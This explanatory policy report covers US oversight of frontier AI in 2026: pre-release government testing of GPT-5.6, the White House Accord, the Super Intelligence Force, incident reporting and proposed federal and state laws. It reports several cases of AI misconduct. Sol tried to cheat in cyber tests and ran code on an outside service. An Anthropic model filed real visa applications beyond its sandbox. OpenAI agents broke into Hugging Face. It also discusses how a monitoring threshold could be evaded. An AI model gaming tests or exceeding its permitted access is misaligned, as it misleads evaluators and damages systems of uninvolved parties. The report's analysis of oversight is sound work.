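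OpenAI's results give some support to the comparison with Mythos. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. The British AI Security Institute also tested Sol before release, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) summarises its findings. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended networks if it was already inside them and someone directed it to.

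The testing company Irregular was less impressed, judging Sol's overall hacking abilities to be level with GPT-5.5's or slightly stronger. Sol solved 19 of the company's 197 challenges, which involved finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current software and hardware. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol found real flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but could not build a complete attack from them without help. OpenAI therefore rated it "High" for cyber capability, one level below "Critical".

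This seems like enough to justify a short delay for Sol. The case for holding back Luna is much weaker. On OpenAI's internal set of hacking puzzles, Luna scored below GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use. But all three new models did slightly better than their predecessors on a test of attacking web applications, so Luna wasn't weaker in every respect. Officials may have wanted to test the whole family before deciding, or nobody may have asked for separate treatment.

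### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI disagreed with the government about who should choose the first users and how long access should be limited to them, but it did not object to testing or to a staged release. Altman wrote on X that he had nothing against extensive safety testing, but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers". OpenAI gave its own reasons for a phased release in the launch post, saying that Sol was a large step up in capability and that no benchmark can cover every way people might use it.

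OpenAI argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including businesses, foreign partners and cyber defenders. The point about defenders is the strongest, because OpenAI's testing suggested that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. If so, security teams outside the group of 20 lost more from the two-week limit than attackers did. OpenAI warns in the system card that this advantage for defenders may shrink as models get better at attacking.

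Officials can reasonably reply that OpenAI had a commercial interest in claiming that Sol favours defenders, and that the claim depends partly on safeguards the government wanted time to test. Two weeks is a short delay for checking it. Intelligence agencies may also know that an ordinary-looking customer is a front for a foreign government, which OpenAI's sales staff would struggle to discover. This supports letting officials object to suspicious names within a few days, but it doesn't explain why a well-known American company should need individual approval, or why the list should stop at 20.

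OpenAI said it had accepted the limits because they were the best way to get to a broad release within weeks, and that it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". It didn't say what the process should contain. The events of that week suggest that, at a minimum, a developer should know which office's agreement is final. Altman had shared his plan with senior officials and still got a call from a cabinet secretary who wanted more of them involved.

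### What the government tested, and what changed

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing a single source, reported that CAISI did more testing before the public release and that OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. The Next Web (2026) reported that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were also involved. Nobody has described the tests. Given the stated worry about safeguards, testers probably tried to get Sol to help with cyberattacks, but this is a guess.

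On the day of the public release, Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". If the changes were substantial, this is some of the better evidence that federal testing has improved a frontier model before the public could use it. However, Altman had a reason to speak favorably of the process, because he would need the same officials' goodwill for his next model.

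The changes are hard to identify. The July system card describes new classifiers for Sol and Terra that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause an answer that looks dangerous. The June launch post doesn't mention them. OpenAI might have added them during the talks, or it might have already had them and left them out of a short post. At least one large safety effort clearly came earlier, since both documents cite the same 700,000 hours of processor time spent on automated searches for jailbreaks.

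CAISI does not appear to have published anything about GPT-5.6, which is consistent with the administration's instruction in June that it stop releasing its assessments. The system card's external evaluations of Sol's capabilities and alignment came from the British institute, Irregular, SecureBio (a non-profit that studies biological risks), METR (which measures how well models work on their own) and Apollo Research (which tests models for deception). The public can therefore read the British government's findings about OpenAI's model but not the American government's.

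Some of the published findings were awkward for OpenAI. The British institute reported that Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples in its cyber tests, and once set off a security alert at the institute by running code on an outside service. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of tasks that Sol can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, so METR did not consider the measurement reliable. Publishing these findings did not stop OpenAI from going ahead with the public release, which makes it harder to argue that CAISI couldn't have published even a short summary.

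The government also disputed that it had approved anything. Axios reported on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. CNA's *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. A White House official then told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted", and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

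This is a fair description of the June order, which rules out mandatory licensing, but not of what happened to GPT-5.6, if Altman's memo was accurate about officials approving individual customers. A week earlier, Lutnick had also publicly used the word "approve" about Fable 5. The official's position leaves developers unable to appeal a refusal or ask for a deadline, because the government maintains that there was no decision to make.

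## The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In June, the administration had dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI separately and on different terms. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a single agreement with six companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is about how companies should control their own models. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence, though researchers usually reserve the term for a hypothetical system far more capable than people.

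The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft does have a testing agreement with the Commerce Department, which Meta apparently lacks. Meta and Nvidia also publish open-weight models, which officials reportedly left out of the cyber testing framework, but the accord doesn't exempt them.

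### What the companies promised

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits". The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the signatories and the White House announced several. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them.

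| Layer | What each company promised | Date set in December | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and to stop them hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Which tests to run, and how much risk is too much |
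| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix problems | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a launch |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 | Who does it, what they may see, and whether they publish |
| Independent board committee | To oversee the controls and receive the teams' and auditors' reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | What counts as independent |

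The deadlines are in a slightly odd order, since under them companies should hire auditors a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. An auditor could use January to learn how the company works, but could hardly report on compliance before the standards exist.

A bigger weakness is that the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer's monitoring system raises an alarm when an agent contacts an outside website more than 100 times an hour. An agent that breaks into a website with a single request won't trigger it, yet the auditor could truthfully report that the alarm works as designed. To find the problem, someone has to evaluate the design itself or test what the agent can do.

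The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, which might eventually fix this. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text creates no common auditor and no single testing method. One company could pay for months of adversarial testing while another pays a consultant to read its policies, and both would have an external auditor. According to its summary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that a credible audit market also keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. If the accord's companies can choose their own auditors, one that finds many faults may lose the contract to one that finds few.

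The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the companies' meetings may also raise antitrust concerns. It notes that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. It is probably fairly safe legally for the companies to agree on how to test for biological risk, but agreeing to delay a launch until every competitor has passed the test would be much riskier without a law that permits it.

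### How the accord differs from testing agreements

The accord has two advantages over CAISI's bilateral agreements. It is public, and its wording is the same for all six companies. The memoranda are not public, so nobody outside the government and the developers can tell whether their wording is the same.

However, the companies didn't promise to give the government access to a model, which is the purpose of the testing agreements. Under the accord, the reports go to the company's own board, and officials might learn the results if the company chooses to share them. A developer could comply fully without any federal tester seeing its next model, so the accord can't replace the testing agreements.

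The accord's intended scope is also unclear. Its opening refers to every company "training and deploying frontier models". Crowell & Moring note that few companies train such models but a great many deploy them, and it remains to be seen whether the companies that only deploy them will adopt the accord. A bank that builds a customer service agent on Claude can monitor what the agent does but cannot inspect how Anthropic trained the model.

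### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. He is a lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

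The Force must recommend what role the government should play in AI, after consulting groups that include consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then. That gives it until about 12 February 2027. The charter lets the administration extend the work or transfer it elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

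At its October meeting the Force set up three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael leads the committee on incident reporting, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton also runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The president's science advisers are to write a study of AI risks, led by David Sacks, who had publicly defended the export controls on Anthropic. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Attendees did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan relays.

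The Force has no statutory authority, as Stan notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), but its leaders have powers in their own jobs. Ferguson's agency can investigate companies, for instance, and Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Justice Department has since announced its own AI task force, which will coordinate the department's cases and act as its main contact with Clayton's group, according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

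### Incident reporting

The Force's first case came from a test at Anthropic. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August, Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

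Anthropic reported the episode itself. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". On 15 October the Force assigned Michael to design a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, including monitoring agents, preserving evidence, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or security measures, without instructions from the operator or an attacker. The visa applications fit this definition fairly well. It excludes cases where a criminal jailbreaks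 a model and directs it to attack a hospital, because the model is following an attacker's instructions. Michael's system should cover both cases, so its definition will have to be broader than the guidance's.

Clayton said on 17 October that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the Force was considering mandatory reporting. By its 12 November meeting, it was relying more on incentives. Officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents over the next 12 months to make companies more willing to report them, according to a Bloomberg story that Shorouk News relayed in Arabic.

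This is a reasonable trade if it brings in reports that companies would otherwise hide. A company's lawyers will hesitate to send the government a detailed account of a break-in if the FTC can use it against the company a month later. But the FTC and the Justice Department are the enforcers Clayton had named in October. If they hold back for a year, a company that trains its agents carelessly has less to fear from them, although private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue.

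A report also has limited value if only the developer investigates the incident, as the research organisation GovAI argues in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The paper found that existing rules don't reliably lead to reports or independent investigations, and that the public learned about recent incidents mainly from researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. California officials, for example, said the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

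### CAISI's new name and the NSA's role

CAISI became CAISSI because of Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on the same day as the accord. The order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications as far as the law allows. It kept the existing legal definition of AI for the time being and gave officials 60 days to propose a new one. CNA was using the centre's new name by 12 October.

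There is much less sign that its duties have changed. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reproduces the list of duties that the Commerce Department gave the centre in June 2025, which included writing security guidelines and working with other agencies. The October guidance fits both. The list doesn't mention incident reporting, so Michael's assignment didn't take a listed task away from the centre. The list also includes making voluntary agreements with private evaluators as well as developers. The centre could use such agreements to draw up common terms for the accord's auditors, but the administration has assigned Clayton and Cairncross to implement the accord.

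None of the Force's four leaders is from the Commerce Department. The centre's main link to the Force is probably Cairncross, who helps manage the centre. The NSA is closer to the Force's chair, Clayton, because it belongs to the intelligence community he heads. The NSA also has its own Super Intelligence Security Center, which co-wrote the incident guidance, according to the NSA's press release (2026).

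Testing before release still seems to run under the June executive order. Lutnick, Cairncross and Kratsios discussed it at the Force's November meeting. In February, the Force might recommend moving or merging these responsibilities, but for now it has added another group of officials developers must keep informed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing a form of private oversight in which developers would let third-party evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

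An evaluator embedded in a company could follow a model through training and watch how staff use it, which a government tester usually can't do. The evaluator might notice an agent breaking out during an internal test, long before CAISI or the NSA received the finished model.

Independence is harder to judge. An embedded evaluator needs the developer's permission to stay and may also depend on the developer for money. Government testers don't depend on developers for money, but they answer to political officials who can tell them not to publish. A private evaluator may be freer to criticise a model in public if its contract protects that right, but it would probably know less about classified threats. Neither it nor CAISI has the legal power to delay a release, though CAISI's parent department can use export controls.

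OpenAI had some form of embedded evaluators by 19 November, when Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* mentioned its "new somewhat embedded evaluators". The word "somewhat" suggests they may not be able to see everything an employee can. It is unclear whether Anthropic's evaluators have started work. The accord doesn't require the other four signatories to embed anyone. It allows an "evaluator" to serve as the external auditor, so Anthropic and OpenAI might meet both commitments with the same people.

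Earlier outside investigations suggest that the terms of access will matter a lot. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons about building safer systems, but GovAI found that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. A permanent evaluator could have the same problem if the company decides which questions it can investigate.

### Self-policing and speed

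The obvious objection to the accord is that companies would largely check themselves. Each company writes its own controls, employs the team that monitors them, chooses the auditor and appoints the board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court. If an auditor finds a serious fault and the board ignores it, the accord provides no next step.

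The vice president presented this as a virtue, praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The best argument for the accord is speed, since a bill would have needed hearings, votes and probably months of negotiation over definitions, while agents were already breaking into other companies' systems. The accord also included Meta, which the Commerce Department had failed to bring in by early November. And it leaves room for a statute, since the signatories agreed that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

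But the companies agreed quickly partly because they left the difficult questions for later. Setting dates took another 65 days, and the first deadline falls about three months after the signing. In the meantime, according to Zvi, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released two versions of GPT-6.2, and Google released Hydrogen and Neon. These companies had safety teams before the accord, so the models may have been tested, but they came out before the accord required anyone to hire an auditor. This weakens the claim that a voluntary text offers immediate protection.

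Companies have also agreed quickly to voluntary terms before. President Biden obtained safety commitments from a similar group in July and September 2023, as Crowell & Moring point out. The 2026 accord improves on a bare promise by involving auditors and boards, who may be reluctant to sign off on controls that later fail in public. It might also have some indirect legal force, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. A developer that advertises an independent audit and never has one could face FTC action. That would help only in fairly blatant cases, because a company can hardly break a promise to meet standards that it wrote and can rewrite.

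## Proposals in Congress for a national testing law

Congress has passed no statute specifically for the testing agreements, the classified cyber framework or the September accord. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or require testing of certain models before release. Members of both parties have made several proposals, but Congress had not enacted any of them by early December.

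### What a statute could add

Most directly, a statute could oblige developers to submit their models. Federal testers now see an unreleased model only if its developer offers it.

A statute could also set terms for delaying or withdrawing a dangerous model. The Commerce Department relied on export rules to act against Fable 5, but it is doubtful whether those rules applied. A law written for the purpose could specify what officials have to prove, how long an order lasts and which court hears an appeal.

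The House science committee's bill from June would authorise funding for CAISI, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations act.

Unlike Biden's reporting duty, a statute would outlast the president who signs it, though later presidents might not enforce it. An administration that dislikes the law can miss deadlines, leave posts empty or find very few violations. The discretion a bill leaves to officials therefore matters almost as much as the duties it lists.

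### The Great American AI Act and its successor

On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his testing order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft covered frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

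The draft would have made CAISI a permanent part of the Commerce Department, to develop voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The contents page of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) also lists rules for frontier developers on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

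If kept as a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its drafters split it up, and eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the science committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The rules on catastrophic risk became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July.

The sponsors had spent seven weeks revising those rules. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. ARI, another advocacy group, was less favorable in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The introduced bill no longer protects whistleblowers. It lets any member of the public report an incident to the government in confidence, but an employee who does so could still lose their job.

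### What the FRONTIER Act requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold in Biden's order. Its duties increase with company size, measured over the previous three years.

- Every developer of such a model has to publish a report on it before or at release, and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
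- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending also has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it does.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending also has to hire an "independent verification organisation", which needs a government licence, to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

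A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The bill doesn't require the government to test a model before release. The release report contains the developer's own risk assessments, and the company can publish it at launch, when it is too late for an official to object. The bill mainly covers audits and disclosure, and it would not replace CAISI's tests. It doesn't mention CAISI, and gives the supervisory work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

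The verifiers would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, much more than the public would see. They would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Covering these models improves on a review at release, because several of the 2026 break-ins happened during companies' own tests. Verifiers would report at least every six months, and within seven days if they concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

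They would also be more independent than the accord's auditors. The government would license them, set rules on conflicts of interest and receive their reports at the same time as the developer. But the developer would still choose its verifier from the licensed ones, and the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Losing the licence would be the main penalty for careless work.

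The proposed standard is surprisingly permissive. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage. The expected loss is $100 million, and a popular model could easily produce more benefit than that. Many people would still object to a company taking that risk, particularly if they would bear the damage while the company kept much of the profit.

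The law's effect also depends on the officials who carry it out. The duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with capacity to take on work, so it never begins if no organisation meets the standard or the Under Secretary never grants a licence. The Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold but can't lower it, so if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

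Breaking these rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day. For a developer that had just passed $5 billion in revenue over three years, or about $4.6 million a day, the maximum penalty for one violation would be more than a fifth of daily revenue. For a developer earning $50 billion a year, it would be less than 1%.

### Power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Before issuing it, the secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would have to describe the risk and the conditions for ending the restrictions. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with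 new findings.

The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order, and the department would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The department would have to show that the evidence supported the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million per day, and anyone who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

These rules would have given Anthropic more information in June 2026, but might not have ended the restrictions sooner. A provisional order issued on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, whereas the actual controls ended on 30 June. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order followed, so the government could keep a model off the market for six weeks without having to defend the order in court on any other grounds.

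In return, developers would get some protection from improvised restrictions, because the bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter about Fable 5, for example, cited foreign military intelligence, which a future secretary might argue is an ordinary export concern.

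Under a bill drafted by Anthropic, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill uses the same thresholds for deaths and damage as the FRONTIER Act, but the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

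Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design after its experience in June. The design still has merit, because a judge would have made both sides produce evidence about the bypass during the dispute. The drawback is delay in a real emergency, though federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The judge would also need technical help to weigh the evidence.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and other proposals

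Only one of the main proposals, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes close to requiring government testing before release. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed it in September 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a computing threshold would have to take part in a Department of Energy programme before putting their models on the market.

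The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up the programme, which would offer standardised and classified tests, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The department is a plausible choice because it runs national laboratories with powerful computers and experience of classified work. But it would be building a second testing centre when CAISI already has agreements with most of the major developers.

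The bill defines harm much more broadly than the FRONTIER Act. An "adverse AI incident" would include significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or labour markets, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Tests before release can measure whether a model breaks into a practice network, but not what it will do to wages in five years. Such effects may be worth studying, but they are poor grounds for deciding whether a model can launch.

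These accounts describe a duty to take part in testing and mention no pass mark. The department would instead send Congress a plan for a permanent system within 360 days. The programme would last seven years unless Congress renewed it, so a president could not end it alone, but opponents could let it expire.

Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care generally requires a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. It can cover dangers that no benchmark yet measures, but companies may not learn exactly what it requires until a regulator or court decides a case.

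Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would create a NIST-led process to test and verify models, which is closer to CAISI's existing work. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest, banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced development until Congress had set up a safety agency.

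The table compares the four proposals whose terms are clearest.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who examines the model or company | What triggers action | What failure leads to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Developers above a computing threshold | Department of Energy | A plan to market a model | No marketing without taking part; no described pass mark | Not enacted |
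| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Outside auditors and licensed verifiers | Release, an incident, or a regular audit | Corrective action, fines, or an emergency order if the risk is imminent | Not enacted; 11 co-sponsors in November |
| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers, by training and either AI revenue or research spending | The developer, then registered outside evaluators | A new model, an incident, or a regular review | A judge could halt the model if the risk is grave and near | Private draft, shared with Congress |
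| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies the bill would define as covered | It sets up no testing in Crowell & Moring's account | Certain catastrophic incidents | Homeland Security could order a shutdown | Not enacted |

### The White House and the states

The dispute over these bills is largely about preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In its March 2026 proposal for a unified approach, the National Policy Framework for AI, the White House asked Congress for little on national-security risks. It recommended that Congress work with industry and, if necessary, "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Such plans would not give federal testers access to any models.

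The White House opposed state rules before it published the framework. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes how the White House helped stop a bill in Utah. The bill, proposed by Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Utah Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". There was no equivalent federal law to protect Utah residents.

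Three larger states have enacted laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to a summary by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The law also requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits of companies' compliance starting in 2028. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) notes that SB 53 inspired the other two states' frameworks.

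These laws make companies disclose their precautions, and none of the requirements Tam describes makes a developer wait for a state to test its model. A CAISI evaluation alone would not satisfy these laws, because the developer would still have to publish its safety framework and report incidents. SB 53 lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard roughly as strict as its own, but this applies only to incident reports, so the developer would still have to publish the framework.

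The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Developers would then follow only the federal rules on those subjects. A state might argue in court, however, that the word "new" exempts laws already in force.

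The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower in subject than that of the June draft, which would have displaced state laws on how companies develop models. Saxena reported that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would have preempted a California law on summaries of training data, for instance. The FRONTIER Act would probably not affect that law, since the disclosures it requires aren't mainly about catastrophic risk. But the draft's preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, while the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date.

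The bill could also leave a gap in regulation, because its preemption would take effect on enactment, while the federal duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor would begin a year later. During that year, California might be unable to enforce its own framework requirement. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that keeps each state rule in force until its federal replacement begins.

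In return, state attorneys general could request federal incident reports and verifiers' findings, and could sue developers that broke the federal rules. The bill also leaves states free to regulate how people use AI, to protect children and to set conditions for their own purchases. The federal deadline for reporting incidents would be 72 hours, compared with 15 days in Fiefia's Utah bill.

The political objections remain strong. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter in June against the draft's three-year freeze, warning that the technology industry would use it in court against state measures. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Broadband Breakfast reported that in November Trahan published a summary of a version that would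 keep more protective state laws in force. If Congress adopted that version, a developer that met the federal standard might still have to do more in Illinois or California.

Companies' strongest argument against state laws is the cost of meeting conflicting ones. TechTarget's *Developers facing a patchwork of competing AI safety regulations* (2026) quotes Bhagwat Swaroop, head of the software company Sonatype, who considers different state laws manageable if they aim for the same outcomes. When states passed their own laws on reporting data breaches, he said, companies built to the strictest standard. Conflicting technical requirements would be more expensive. Orders in Oregon and California both deal with emergency shutdown mechanisms, and a developer can't easily build a different one into the same model for each state.

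This suggests a federal standard for technical features and a federal minimum for disclosure that states could exceed. Publishing an extra document for Illinois is a small cost for a company that spends billions on AI.

### Who wants a federal law

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The company had already published a blueprint for a federal framework. It has practical reasons to want one set of rules, because it spent part of the summer working out which officials had to agree to the release of GPT-5.6.

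The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint, including evaluations of severe risks, comparable public reports and third-party audits, depend on methods that don't yet exist. A law ordering audits by next January wouldn't make auditors agree by then on what a good audit looks like. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for this by giving the department 180 days to write rules and delaying the verification duty until someone is able to carry out the verification.

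Anthropic's draft is more specific about when the government could block a model, and both companies accept binding duties of some kind. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September, at the same conference as Obernolte, that large developers and safety advocates both already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. They may agree partly because the largest developers already do much of this. A company with a safety framework on its website can easily comply with a duty to publish one, but a slow government test could make it miss a launch.

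Some advocates want stronger audits. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports audits for all frontier developers, praised the FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption and auditing provisions but wanted further improvements. In the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), she argued that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful and their reasoning becomes less clear. This is a good reason to develop auditing now, even if the first audits are crude.

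Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry, which he considers vital to global competition and the stock market. The uncertainty that Ziosi describes is a stronger argument against licensing every model. AI changes so quickly that a law passed too early may lock in bad methods, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California makes companies disclose evidence first, then uses it to write better rules later. This makes sense for risks that build up slowly, but works less well for a model that can break into other companies' systems, because the most informative evidence may come from an actual break-in.

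### Prospects in the new Congress

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. On 4 December the Associated Press was still describing guardrails as an opportunity for the next Congress. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

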